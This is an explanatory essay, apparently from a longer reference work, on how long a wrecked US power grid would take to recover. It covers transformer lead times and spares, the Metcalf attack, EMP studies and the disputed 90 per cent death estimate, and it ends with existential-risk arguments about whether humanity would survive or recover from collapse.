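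Finished transformers weigh roughly 150 to 400 tons. The heaviest travel by rail on Schnabel cars, which hold the load between two halves of the car. North America has only a few dozen Schnabel cars. Planners have to find a route with strong enough bridges and large enough tunnels, and the transformer may need a special road trailer for the last few miles. At the substation, crews reattach the parts removed for the journey, refill the oil and test everything again.

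The Department of Energy estimates that the United States has tens of thousands of large power transformers, including about 2,000 rated at 345 kilovolts or more. US buyers acquired roughly 750 new ones in 2019, of which 137 were made in domestic factories and 617, or 82 per cent, were made abroad. Siemens Energy expects its first American plant for large units to start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have the country's largest such plant running by 2028, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*.

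### Lead times in 2025 and 2026

In the second quarter of 2025, American buyers of power transformers waited an average of 128 weeks, ten fewer than in the previous quarter, according to a quarterly survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The average was 143 weeks for generator step-up units, which connect power stations to the grid (POWER Magazine reports 144).

Reports from 2026 give longer times, though for the slowest orders. In May, pv magazine (2026) cited analysts at the consultancy PwC, who put lead times for high-capacity units at up to four years. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*, published in November, reports that an order can take more than three years. Some buyers could wait four years even if the average were still two and a half, so these reports do not establish that the typical wait has grown since the survey.

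The lead time for large transformers used to be much shorter. In 2012 the Department of Energy put it at 5 to 16 months. The machines have changed little since then, so most of the additional time is probably spent waiting for factory slots and materials. In an emergency, a manufacturer could move an affected utility to the front of the queue, and a government could order its domestic factories to do so, but other buyers would then wait longer.

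The queue for transformers may not shrink soon. In Yao and Dvorkin's model of rapid demand growth, the United States is more than 28 per cent short of grid equipment by 2030. The shortfall for transformers alone is nearly 15 per cent, according to *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). Manufacturers keep much of their capacity data private, so Yao and Dvorkin estimated supply from the availability of materials, and their model could miss bottlenecks or spare capacity in factories. Wood Mackenzie, however, expects the shortage of generator step-up units to narrow from more than 700 in 2025 to 140 by 2030.

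Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, denies that there is a shortage. He told POWER Magazine that a standard substation unit could arrive 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings, and he blamed utilities for refusing to look beyond their usual suppliers. Tarver has an interest in saying this, since he adds 12 to 15 per cent to the factory price, and the magazine could not confirm how widely the claim holds. Even if Tarver is right, a utility that began ordering after an attack would wait more than a year.

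### Why a lead time is not a blackout

The Department of Energy concluded in *Large Power Transformer Resilience*, a 2024 report to Congress, that even the worst power outage would generally be much shorter than the time needed to replace a transformer. Utilities can install spares, reroute power and bring in temporary generators while they wait for a replacement.

The N-1 criterion requires operators to run the grid so that it keeps working if any single transformer fails. Suppose a substation has three transformers, each loaded to 60 per cent of its rating. If one fails, the other two carry 90 per cent each and no customer loses power. If two fail, the third would have to carry 180 per cent, so operators must shift customers to other substations or cut some of them off.

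A transformer can run above its rating for a while, but the extra heat breaks down the paper around its coils faster. A common engineering rule is that the rate of ageing doubles with every six degrees Celsius of extra temperature. By that rule, a month at twelve degrees too hot uses up four months of the transformer's life, which a utility might accept in an emergency. In cold weather, the same transformer can carry more load without overheating. Yao and Dvorkin tested a scheme that adjusts ratings to the conditions and found that it only partly relieved shortages.

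Temporary generators work best for small shortfalls. A typical lorry-mounted diesel set produces one or two megawatts, so replacing 100 megawatts would take at least fifty of them and a steady supply of fuel. If the lost transformer belonged to a power station, operators may not need temporary generators, because other stations can often make up the output.

### Spares, and how fast crews can install them

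According to the department's 2024 report, American utilities held spares in 2016 equal to 116 per cent of the large transformers in service at the country's most crucial substations, and they have added more since. These are substations whose loss could make an interconnection unstable, split it uncontrollably or start a cascade.

That definition makes the figure less reassuring than it sounds. The spares outnumber the transformers at a select group of substations, but the whole fleet is many times larger. A substation can also be hard to do without even if it isn't crucial to stability. One that is the only source of power for a mid-sized city might fall outside the group because its failure would not spread, yet its customers could wait longest for a replacement.

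Utilities have several ways to share what they hold:

- Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program must sell spares to another member that loses a substation to terrorism, once the president has declared an emergency.
- SpareConnect puts owners of compatible equipment in touch with one another, but nobody has to sell.
- Grid Assurance, a company that several utilities set up, buys transformers and stores them in warehouses for its subscribers.
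- RESTORE is an agreement among a smaller group of utilities to sell each other equipment after a disaster.

Utilities had never used some of these schemes when the department reported in 2024. Nobody knows how quickly a company would give up its only spare transformer if it feared being attacked next.

The best evidence on how quickly a large transformer can be replaced comes from a 2012 trial by the Department of Homeland Security and industry partners. They built three single-phase transformers, each handling one of the three currents in a normal transmission line, so that every unit was small enough to travel by road. Crews drove them from Missouri to Texas, installed them and had them running in under six days. Because these transformers were built for rapid replacement, the trial is weaker evidence about the conventional spares that most utilities own. The crews also knew in advance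 where they were going.

A conventional spare may not suit the site. Its voltages must match even in an emergency, and it may still have the wrong impedance, which measures how strongly a transformer opposes the flow of current. An impedance mismatch is tolerable in an emergency, but it reduces the load that transformers can carry together. Two transformers connected in parallel share their load in inverse proportion to impedance. If a spare with an impedance of 12 per cent joins an equally rated unit at 8 per cent, the old unit takes 60 per cent of the load and reaches its limit while the spare still has a third of its capacity unused. The pair can then carry only about 1.67 times the rating of one unit, whereas a matched pair could carry twice that rating.

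Many spares are also stored beside the transformers they are meant to replace. This makes sense for an ordinary breakdown, because the utility doesn't have to move 200 tons of equipment across the country, but a fire or an attack could destroy both. Storing spares elsewhere means paying for a warehouse and for heavy transport later. The US Government Accountability Office's *Electricity Grid* (2023) found that the costs of buying and moving large transformers prevent some utilities from keeping any spares.

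### The Metcalf shooting

According to ASIS's *Utility Attacks* (2014), somebody fired on the Metcalf substation in California for nearly 19 minutes in April 2013, disabling 17 large transformers and causing more than $15 million in damage. Nobody has been convicted of the attack.

No local blackout followed. Operators rerouted power around the substation, nearby power stations raised their output, and the utility asked customers to use less. The utility had the substation working again in about four weeks.

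Repairs could go that fast because the attack had disabled the transformers without destroying them. The damage bill is consistent with this, at less than $1 million per transformer when a new large one costs several million. Metcalf is therefore good evidence that a strong grid can lose a large substation without losing customers, but it provides little evidence of how long replacing 17 destroyed transformers would take. The timing also helped operators avoid outages, since demand is low at night in April. On a hot August afternoon, they would have had less spare capacity on other lines.

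The attack led to a mandatory physical security standard for important substations, which took effect in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* describes the attack as a turning point for the industry.

### The claim about nine substations

On 13 March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that saboteurs could black out the whole United States by disabling nine key substations, citing an unpublished analysis by FERC, the federal energy regulator. According to an internal memo quoted in the article, the loss of nine substations and a transformer manufacturer would shut down the entire US grid for at least 18 months. Senator Lisa Murkowski then sent FERC a long list of questions, and the answers make it possible to trace each claim to its source.

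FERC did carry out the analysis. Early in 2013 its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, told staff engineers to identify the critical points in each of the three American interconnections. They used power-flow software, which calculates how electricity redistributes when part of the network is lost. They presented their results on 20 March and answered Wellinghoff's further questions in a second presentation on 12 April, according to FERC's *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Both presentations took place before the Metcalf shooting.

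FERC's *Attachment Question 2*, a log of the documents behind each statement in the article, lists only an internal email for the 18-month figure. Len Tao, the director of external affairs, wrote the email on 25 June 2013 to help Wellinghoff prepare for a meeting with national security staff at the White House. Tao is a lawyer and had not seen the engineers' study. The email relied on conversations with Wellinghoff and reflected the chairman's views at the time, according to FERC's *First Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. When the newspaper asked for comment, Tao replied, "I do not have an informed opinion" about the effect of losing specific substations.

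The article's other estimate, a blackout of "weeks, if not months", has somewhat better support. FERC links it to the email, the second staff presentation, a staff summary and a speech by Wellinghoff. But the log includes any document "related to" a statement, and the presentations remain confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers estimated how long the blackout would last or only found that the network would collapse.

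A power-flow model could not have produced either duration by itself, because it represents lines, generators and demand but not repair crews, spare transformers or lorries. There is no published calculation behind the 18-month figure, though Wellinghoff had seen the study and may have had reasons to expect a very long blackout. FERC also had a motive to play down the leak, which embarrassed it.

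The claim is less plausible because it relies partly on destroying a transformer manufacturer. American factories supplied 18 per cent of the large transformers sold to US buyers in 2019, so destroying one would leave most of the supply untouched. Eighteen months was close to the longest lead times of the period, so whoever first proposed the figure may have assumed that the country would stay dark until new transformers arrived.

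More plausibly, a cascade would leave most equipment intact, and operators would then carry out a black start that works around the missing substations. Areas that depended on those substations would get less power than before, some for a long time. The restart could well take days or weeks, because any grid would have trouble with fuel and communications.

### A worked example

A hypothetical region uses 6,000 megawatts, delivered through 24 large transformers carrying 250 megawatts each. An attack destroys 12 of them, cutting the supply in half. The utility can reroute power around three of the lost units, and it finds compatible spares for seven more. The last two have to come from a factory, which takes 128 weeks, although temporary generators eventually cover 400 of the 500 megawatts those two had carried.

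The table uses the measure of lost service from the recovery curve, the share of supply missing multiplied by the time it is missing:

| Transformers lost | Supply missing (megawatts) | For how long | Lost service (days of total outage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, bypassed | 750 | 3 days | 0.4 |
| Seven, replaced by spares | 1,750 | 6 weeks | 12.3 |
| Two, before the generators arrive | 500 | 8 weeks | 4.7 |
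| Two, with generators running | 100 | 120 more weeks | 14.0 |
| All twelve | | | 31.3 |

Service is back to 62.5 per cent on the third day, about 92 per cent after six weeks and just over 98 per cent after eight weeks. The region loses as much electricity as it would in a total outage of 31 days. If it had stayed dark until the last transformer arrived, it would have lost 896 days' worth. An initial cascade might also black out the other half of the region, but if crews restored that half within a day, it would add only half a day to the total.

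The last 100 megawatts account for nearly half of the loss because they are missing for so long. However, a shortage below 2 per cent probably does much less harm per megawatt-hour than the deep shortage of the first weeks.

Full repair takes longer than restoring service. The utility has used seven spares and is operating without the three transformers it bypassed, so it needs to order replacements for all twelve to recover its old safety margin. In this example, supply is almost entirely recoverable, but the harm to capacity lasts for years.

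### When the spares run out

The outcome changes quickly as the losses grow. Let N be the number of transformers destroyed, s the number of spares that fit, b the number that operators can bypass, c the power each one carried and G the output of temporary generators. The shortage that remains until the factories deliver is

U = c(N − s − b) − G

or zero if the result is negative. With the values above (s = 7, b = 3, c = 250 and G = 400), the region can lose 11 transformers without any long shortage. The twelfth takes it over the edge:

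| Transformers destroyed | Waiting for a factory | Long shortage (megawatts) | Share of normal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 12 | 2 | 100 | 1.7 per cent |
| 16 | 6 | 1,100 | 18 per cent |
| 20 | 10 | 2,100 | 35 per cent |

An attack on 16 transformers is a third larger than one on 12, but it causes a long-term shortage eleven times as large. That shortage, 18 per cent, would force the utility to cut off districts in rotation for more than two years, much as Cuba's does now. This is the point at which an attack seriously reduces the electricity supply itself for years, and not only the safety margin.

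The formula is probably too optimistic for the region at high losses. Bypassing relies on spare capacity in neighbouring equipment, and each further loss uses up some of that capacity, so b should fall as N rises. Nearby regions may send power or lend transformers if they are unharmed, which would move the threshold in the opposite direction. If the same attack hit them, they would compete for the same spares, crews and Schnabel cars.

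For a whole country, the rate at which factories can deliver matters more than the lead time on a single order. American buyers took about 750 large transformers in 2019, or 14 a week. At that rate, replacing 100 destroyed transformers would take seven weeks and replacing 1,000 would take sixteen months, if all other buyers gave up their orders and every unit fitted. Both conditions are unrealistic, since most units suit only one site and most factories are abroad and have customers of their own. Even so, the United States could probably replace several dozen within a year if it used its spares well and gave the affected utilities priority. Replacing many hundreds would take years under almost any assumptions.

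No attacker has destroyed transformers on that scale in a country at peace, and doing so would be very hard for a group that had to reach each substation in person. An electromagnetic pulse might damage many at once, and so might malicious software, if software can break transformers at all. Replacement would still be possible as long as some country could make the steel, wind the coils and ship the transformers, so the harm to the grid would last years but would not be permanent.

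## What a year without electricity would do to a country

Engineers can rebuild a wrecked grid within years, but many of the people who depend on it might die first. The best-known estimate is that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year of losing their grid. If that is right, a country could lose most of its people because of equipment damage that can be repaired within years.

### Where the 90 per cent figure came from

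The figure comes from American debates about the electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. A pulse can damage electrical equipment over a vast area without directly hurting anyone. Congress created a panel of nine experts, the EMP Commission, to assess the threat, largely at the urging of Maryland congressman Roscoe Bartlett.

*Millions of Americans Could Die* (The National Interest, 2019) quotes an exchange from a House hearing in July 2004, in which Bartlett suggested that if a pulse set the country's technology back a century, the population might shrink by two-thirds. Lowell Wood, one of the commissioners, replied that the continent's population in the late nineteenth century had been almost ten times smaller. Neither man mentioned a calculation of deaths.

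Wood gave a Senate subcommittee the 90 per cent figure in March 2005 as the top of a very wide range. The bottom was an ordinary blackout with "essentially no loss of life", according to the hearing transcript, *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2005). Wood also warned that the forecasts involved two large extrapolations, from nuclear tests in the early 1960s to laboratory equipment, and from the laboratory to a whole country.

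On 10 July 2008, Bartlett told the House Armed Services Committee about a prepublication copy of *One Second After*, a novel by William Forstchen in which a pulse leaves 90 per cent of Americans dead within a year. He asked whether that was realistic. According to the committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), the Commission's chairman, William Graham, answered, "We think that is in the correct range." Graham reasoned that a tenth of the population would be 30 million people, probably about as many as a rural economy could support.

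Later witnesses presented the number with more confidence. Pry (2014), a former member of the Commission's staff, testified in *Electromagnetic Pulse* that nine in ten Americans could die. In July 2014 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, attributed an estimate of two-thirds to the Commission and one of 90 per cent to "other experts", in testimony published by FDD (2014), a Washington think-tank. A year later, Woolsey (2015) attributed the 90 per cent to the Commission itself. Woolsey also told senators that the Commission's 2008 report dealt briefly with both estimates, according to Power Magazine's *Expert*. But the passages that Graham, Woolsey and Pry have since quoted from that report contain a warning that many people may die and no percentage.

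In a 2019 review in the journal *Energy, Sustainability and Society*, *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, Weiss and Weiss found no published model behind the number and could not validate a primary source for it. They still think a long collapse is possible and want a national plan for surviving one. They cite Pry (2015), in *The EMP Threat*, for the claim and seem to have missed Graham's answer in 2008.

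Graham, Woolsey and Pry defended the warning that October, though they were responding to journalists and did not mention the review. They called the claim that the warning came from the novel a "preposterous falsehood". They are right about the order of events, because Wood had used the figure three years before Bartlett cited the book. In a letter quoted by Israel National News, Forstchen said that the novel drew on the Commission's reports. If so, the novel was never independent evidence for the number. The reviewers' criticism still stands, because the article offers testimony and historical comparisons rather than a model.

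Those comparisons can produce almost any death toll, depending on the year chosen. The United States had about 304 million people in 2008:

| Census year | US population | Fall from the 2008 population |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 31 million | 90 per cent |
| 1880 | 50 million | 83 per cent |
| 1900 | 76 million | 75 per cent |
| 1920 | 106 million | 65 per cent |

Graham's estimate of 30 million survivors is about the US population in 1860. Bartlett's estimate that two-thirds would die leaves about the population of 1920, when most American homes still had no electricity. The land could have fed more people than that, because the country exported grain throughout the period. But Americans in 1900 had millions of working horses, and a much larger share of the population knew how to farm than does today. Past populations therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how many would survive.

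### Four premises

The claim needs more than a bad blackout. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The whole national grid fails.
2. It stays off for about a year.
3. Nothing replaces it, and no effective help comes from outside.
4. Food, water and medicine therefore fail so badly that nearly everyone dies.

If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen about one time in sixteen. Millions could still die if the sequence stopped near the end.

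### Whether the whole grid would fail

A high-altitude nuclear explosion affects a grid in three stages. In the first, E1, gamma rays knock electrons out of the air, and the earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, creating an extremely brief pulse that can destroy electronics. The second, E2, resembles lightning. The third, E3, lasts much longer. Like the solar storm that blacked out Québec in 1989, it drives a nearly direct current through long power lines into transformers. The transformers then overheat and absorb reactive power, which can collapse the grid's voltage even if nothing burns.

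The size of the E3 current is roughly

I = EL / R

where E is the electric field along the line in volts per kilometre, L the line's length and R the resistance of the circuit. Experts disagree about E. The utility-funded research institute EPRI used a peak of about 35 volts per kilometre, while the Commission used 85, based on Soviet tests. In a 100-kilometre line with a circuit resistance of 5 ohms, the first value drives 700 amperes and the second 1,700.

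Power Magazine reports that EPRI's 2019 study found the combined electromagnetic pulses from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could black out a region but not the whole country. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* reports that EPRI also found E3, the slowest of these pulses, could black out several states by itself. A 2010 study by the engineering firm Metatech had found that a single explosion would bring down the entire US grid. Weiss and Weiss call the results incompatible and suspect that readers choose between them based on which institution they trust.

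In OTH Journal in August 2019, a US Air Force task force criticized EPRI's study for assuming only one weapon and relatively weak fields, and for assessing transmission but not power stations or local distribution. The protective relays EPRI tested malfunctioned at 15 to 80 kilovolts, whereas those the Commission tested had failed at 3 to 5, and EPRI did not disclose which models it used.

The task force's comparison with the 2003 blackout casts particular doubt on EPRI's estimate. That blackout grew from a few failed lines. EPRI expected a pulse to disrupt or damage relays at 5 per cent of line terminals, or 15 per cent in a harsher case, yet to cut off only about 40 per cent as much demand as the 2003 blackout did in the same interconnection. The comparison is not conclusive, since control-room failures also contributed to the 2003 cascade, but simultaneous faults at thousands of points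 are well beyond what operators plan for.

Past nuclear tests are little help in predicting how much damage an explosion would do to electrical equipment today. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out only 1 per cent of the street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), but equipment now contains far more delicate electronics than it did then.

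Solar storms are more likely than nuclear weapons to cause E3-like currents, and even in pessimistic forecasts much of the country keeps its power. In a Metatech simulation of a storm as strong as that of 1921, 130 million Americans lost electricity. A 2013 report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that an extreme storm would put 20 to 40 million at risk of losing it. A regional blackout after a nuclear pulse is credible. Several weapons might black out all three American interconnections, but the evidence is inconclusive.

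### Whether it would stay off for a year

Wood told senators in 2005 that an electromagnetic pulse could burn out a few hundred large transformers and that replacing them might take decades. He also said the country had no plan for a black start, which means restarting the grid without outside power, after a continent-wide collapse. Graham said in 2008 that E1, the fast first part of the pulse, could destroy the kind of protective equipment that had saved the machines in the 2003 blackout.

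EPRI's work on heating supports the opposite conclusion. Its engineers passed direct current through a transformer, measured the rise in temperature and used the results to model others. They found that E3 would send large currents through hundreds or thousands of transformers, but too briefly to overheat most of them. Only 3 to 14 were at risk of heat damage, according to EPRI Journal's *From Doomsday to Reality* (2017). Even 14 would be less than 1 per cent of the country's largest units, and utilities could make up for many such losses by using spare transformers and rerouting power.

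The Department of Energy told Congress in a 2024 report on large transformers that the transformer parts researchers had tested withstood the pulse. This weakens the case that a pulse would destroy transformers in large numbers, but it doesn't show that every transformer would survive. It also doesn't show what would happen to an undamaged transformer whose protective relays had failed.

Damaged relays might delay recovery more than damaged transformers would. American grids contain over a million digital relays. Suppose a pulse ruined 50,000 of them and 2,000 crews could each replace two a day. Replacing them all would take about two weeks if utilities had the parts, and months if factories had to make them first. EPRI expects recovery to take about as long as it does after other large blackouts, but only if utilities have already installed protection against E1.

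Much of that protection is still being tested. The U.S. Department of Energy lists pilot projects at two power plants, four substations, a distribution system and a gas pipeline, along with a joint study of whether nuclear plants could keep their reactors and spent fuel cool. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has been studying the danger to power plants, which EPRI's 2019 assessment left out. Campaigners have not accepted the reassuring findings about transformers, and Secure the Grid's *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) includes a draft emergency order to protect transformers.

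This evidence supports a blackout of many weeks better than one of a year. The argument also depends on supply staying near zero. Pumping and treating a country's water takes only a few per cent of its normal electricity, so a grid that had recovered to a tenth of its old output could save many lives if operators sent the power where it was most needed.

### Substitutes and help from outside

Graham argued in 2004 that an electromagnetic pulse would affect too large an area for surrounding regions to help quickly. That is a serious problem in the first weeks, when water runs short and nobody can organise relief for a continent.

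The assumption that no outside help would arrive is much less convincing for a whole year. An electromagnetic pulse over the central United States would reach parts of Canada and Mexico, but not Europe, South America or most of Asia. Feeding 340 million people 2,100 kilocalories a day would take about 210,000 tonnes of grain daily, or three or four large shiploads. Over a year that comes to 77 million tonnes, less than a fifth of the grain that countries normally trade. Unloading the ships and supplying inland cities without grid power would be very hard, and a wider war could stop the ships from sailing. But over a year, other countries would have time to send generators, fuel and engineers as well as food.

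Deaths linked to past outages in Puerto Rico and Iraq came to less than 1 per cent of the population, and no outage on record has killed close to 90 per cent. But past outages involved at least some power or outside help, so they cannot show what a total outage would do.

### Food, water and medicine

The water supply would fail first. The Commission's 2008 report estimated that people can survive three to four days without water. Many people could reach a river or lake, though a desert city such as Phoenix would have far less water within walking distance. Sewage would soon contaminate these sources, and Weiss and Weiss expect outbreaks of diseases such as cholera. Boiling water or adding a little household bleach makes most of it much safer, if people have fuel or bleach and know what to do.

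Graham estimated that cities hold about three days' worth of food. Regional warehouses hold about 30 days' worth of perishable food, most of which would spoil without refrigeration. A person without food can do little after two weeks and usually dies within one or two months. Wood worried most about the next harvest, because tractors need diesel and the pumps that deliver it need electricity. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans now live on farms, compared with nearly 40 per cent in 1900.

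However, US Department of Agriculture surveys in recent years have found roughly 80 million tonnes or more of maize and wheat in storage at the start of September, when maize stocks are near their lowest. That is about a year's calories for everyone in the country. Much of it is animal feed, and most is far from the coastal cities, so famine would come mainly from a failure to move and share food.

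*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) considers a harder case, in which the whole world loses electricity and industry. It estimates how far harvests would fall without manufactured fertiliser, pesticides and machines, and concludes that people could make up the loss by eating crops that now go to animals and biofuel, wasting less food and planting more land.

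Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the crop losses in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024). In the first year, with farmers rationing their remaining fuel and chemicals, global yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would fall by 35 to 48 per cent, and by up to 75 per cent in some heavily industrialised regions. American farms harvest more than 400 million tonnes of grain a year. Even a quarter of that would exceed the 77 million tonnes Americans need, if they could harvest and distribute it.

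These studies show that enough food could exist, but they don't predict that people would get it. To get it, hungry city-dwellers would have to reach farms and quickly learn heavy work, and farmers would have to share. Denkenberger and colleagues later argued for preparing plans and backup radio links so that people would know what to do. Without them, the death toll could be enormous even if grain stores were full.

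Medical care would fail too, including treatments that have no substitute. Roughly half a million Americans depend on dialysis, and most would die within weeks without it. About two million have type 1 diabetes and need insulin. Together these patients make up less than 1 per cent of the population, so even if all of them died, they would account for only a small part of a 90 per cent toll.

A year-long nationwide blackout would probably kill millions of people. A defensible worst case is tens of millions, the estimate Wood attributed to the Commission for an outage of over a year. For 90 per cent of the population to die, the relief effort would have to fail almost everywhere for months, and nobody has published a reason to expect that.

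### Mass death and permanent harm

If the 90 per cent claim were true, about 306 million Americans would die. This would be by far the deadliest disaster in history, and the harm to each person killed would be permanent. The dead would make up less than 4 per cent of humanity, however, and the rest of the world would still have factories, universities, seed stocks and working grids with which to help the American survivors rebuild.

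The country might never return to its old form. By a common estimate, disease and conquest killed about 90 per cent of the people of the Americas in the century or so after 1492. Many of their states and languages disappeared for ever, and nothing since has made up for that. But civilisation continued on other continents, and large societies later grew again in the Americas. Even the complete ruin of one country would permanently harm civilisation only if it spread until no society anywhere could rebuild.

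## Collapse without recovery, and extinction

A disaster could wreck every society on earth and still leave survivors who rebuild. No disaster has yet killed everyone or ended civilisation everywhere for good, so researchers have to draw on evidence from small groups, past plagues and fallen states. Much of their disagreement is about whether a few million survivors, or a few thousand, would eventually recover.

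### What the terms mean

A global catastrophe does serious harm throughout the world, but researchers disagree on how much harm it takes. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, mentions one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, but only about 3 per cent of the world's population, so it would count only under the lower threshold.

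Luisa Rodriguez says civilisation has collapsed when nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, water, transport and government, have been down at the same time for more than six months. These systems could still start working again later, so a collapse is not necessarily permanent. In an unrecoverable collapse, the survivors never rebuild, leaving what Ord (2020) calls "a world without civilization" in *The precipice*.

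The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the wider idea of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applies the term to anything that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and contrasts such disasters with "endurable" ones, which people recover from or learn to cope with. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable for humanity in this sense.

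Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe, and Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) suggest keeping the two terms apart in *The Era of Global Risk*. Greaves adds a further reason in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, which is that humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, and dying out after the longest possible future would hardly be a catastrophe.

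Ord's other two kinds are unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, for example under lasting domination. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) is broader. It includes a civilisation that never collapses but stays forever a little above today's level, far short of what technology could achieve. By that standard, survivors who rebuilt the world of 2026 and never advanced further would still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Critics cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh doubt that most people share Bostrom's picture of a desirable future. The narrower question of whether survivors could regain roughly the civilisation they had lost doesn't depend on that picture.

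### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, though he expected most people to believe the opposite.

Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong, since with 8.2 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion and killing the rest would add 82 million. But the earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If a billion people lived on it throughout that time,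 for a century each, there would be 10¹⁶ more lives, over a million for every person alive now.

Extinction can also seem uniquely bad to people who don't count the future lives it would prevent. The philosopher Robert Adams regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves some loyalty. The survivors of a terrible war could carry it on, whereas extinction would end it.

One objection is that never existing harms nobody, because there is nobody to suffer from it. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord took some comfort from this idea when he was younger. Its reviewer found his later case for caring about the distant future incomplete. If the objection holds, extinction is bad mainly for the people who die in it, so most of the harm is done once 99 per cent of people have died. It also implies that nothing of value would be lost if everyone alive freely chose to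 have no children, which many people find hard to accept.

Another objection is that humanity may not have a long future to lose. A summary of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* describes a model that discounts each future century by the chance that humanity has already died out. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is

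v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction stays at one in six per century, the expected value of the future is only five centuries' worth. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise that to six. This greatly weakens the claim that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives. But five centuries at today's population would still include roughly 55 billion lives, several times the number of people alive now. The expected future would also be much longer if the risk fell after a few dangerous centuries.

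Parfit's comparison also depends on whether the surviving 1 per cent would recover. Let D be the harm of killing everyone now alive, F the value of the future, and R the chance that the survivors recover. The added harm at each step is then

From peace to 99 per cent dead: 0.99D + (1 − R)F

From 99 to 100 per cent dead: 0.01D + RF

If F is much larger than D, killing the last 1 per cent adds more harm than killing the first 99 per cent only when R is above about one half. With a 90 per cent chance of recovery, it adds about nine times as much. With a 10 per cent chance, most of the future's expected value is already lost when the 99 per cent die. Even somebody who shares all of Parfit's values therefore needs an estimate of R. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that very few people have tried to make one.

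### Three stages on the way to extinction

Most disasters stop long before they threaten everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the path to extinction into three stages and match each with a defence:

| Stage | What happens | Ways a disaster gets through | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A catastrophe begins | Nature, ignorance, accident, malice, failure to cooperate, war | Prevention, such as tracking asteroids or enforcing laboratory safety |
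| Scaling | It becomes global | It is huge from the start, works through a point of leverage, or spreads step by step | Response, such as containing an outbreak early |
| Endgame | It kills everyone or stops humanity from lasting | It reaches all people, ruins their environment, or removes an ability they need | Resilience, such as shelters and food reserves |

Nuclear war can reach a large scale because a few people can order the launch of thousands of weapons. An epidemic spreads step by step, which gives people more chances to respond, and acting early helps most. Response plans must remain usable during the disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise, for example, against storing plans for a power cut on computers.

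A disaster could kill everyone directly only if it reached everywhere, travelled with people as a disease does, or involved someone hunting down the survivors. Submarine crews and isolated peoples would be hard to reach. Unrecoverable collapse could cause extinction indirectly and far more slowly. Survivors might live on for thousands of years, then die in a later disaster that an advanced society could have prevented.

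The chance of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe begins, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 10, 20 and 1 per cent, p is 0.02 per cent. Halving any one of them halves p, so cutting e from 1 per cent to 0.5 does as much good as cutting c from 10 per cent to 5. Defenders should therefore compare proportional reductions, and with a large enough budget they should usually invest in all three defences.

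The formula treats one risk at a time, but a catastrophe that leaves survivors may weaken their defences against the next one. Two disasters in quick succession could therefore cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone.

### Whether anyone would survive

Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thought this "exceedingly unlikely" after a disaster that killed half of humanity but spared buildings and the climate. She called it "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99 per cent of people died, amid widespread destruction and a temporarily colder climate. That would leave about 800,000 people, and a group may need only 100 to 1,000 members to have enough genetic variety to last.

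Many city-dwellers would struggle to feed themselves. In the 19th century, more than 100 trained and well-supplied members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for centuries. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers. Leftover food would also give other survivors some time to learn. After the worst disasters, it might last several years because so few people would be sharing it.

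Rodriguez mainly argues that extinction would require every group of survivors to die out. If n groups each have an independent chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group is 99 per cent likely to die out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, each still 99 per cent likely to die out, the chance of extinction is 45 per cent. Rodriguez considers the 99 per cent figure implausible for groups that large.

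The groups might not be independent, however. Let s be the chance of some condition that kills them all, such as a worldwide failure of crops that lasts longer than the food stocks. The chance of extinction becomes

s + (1 − s)qⁿ

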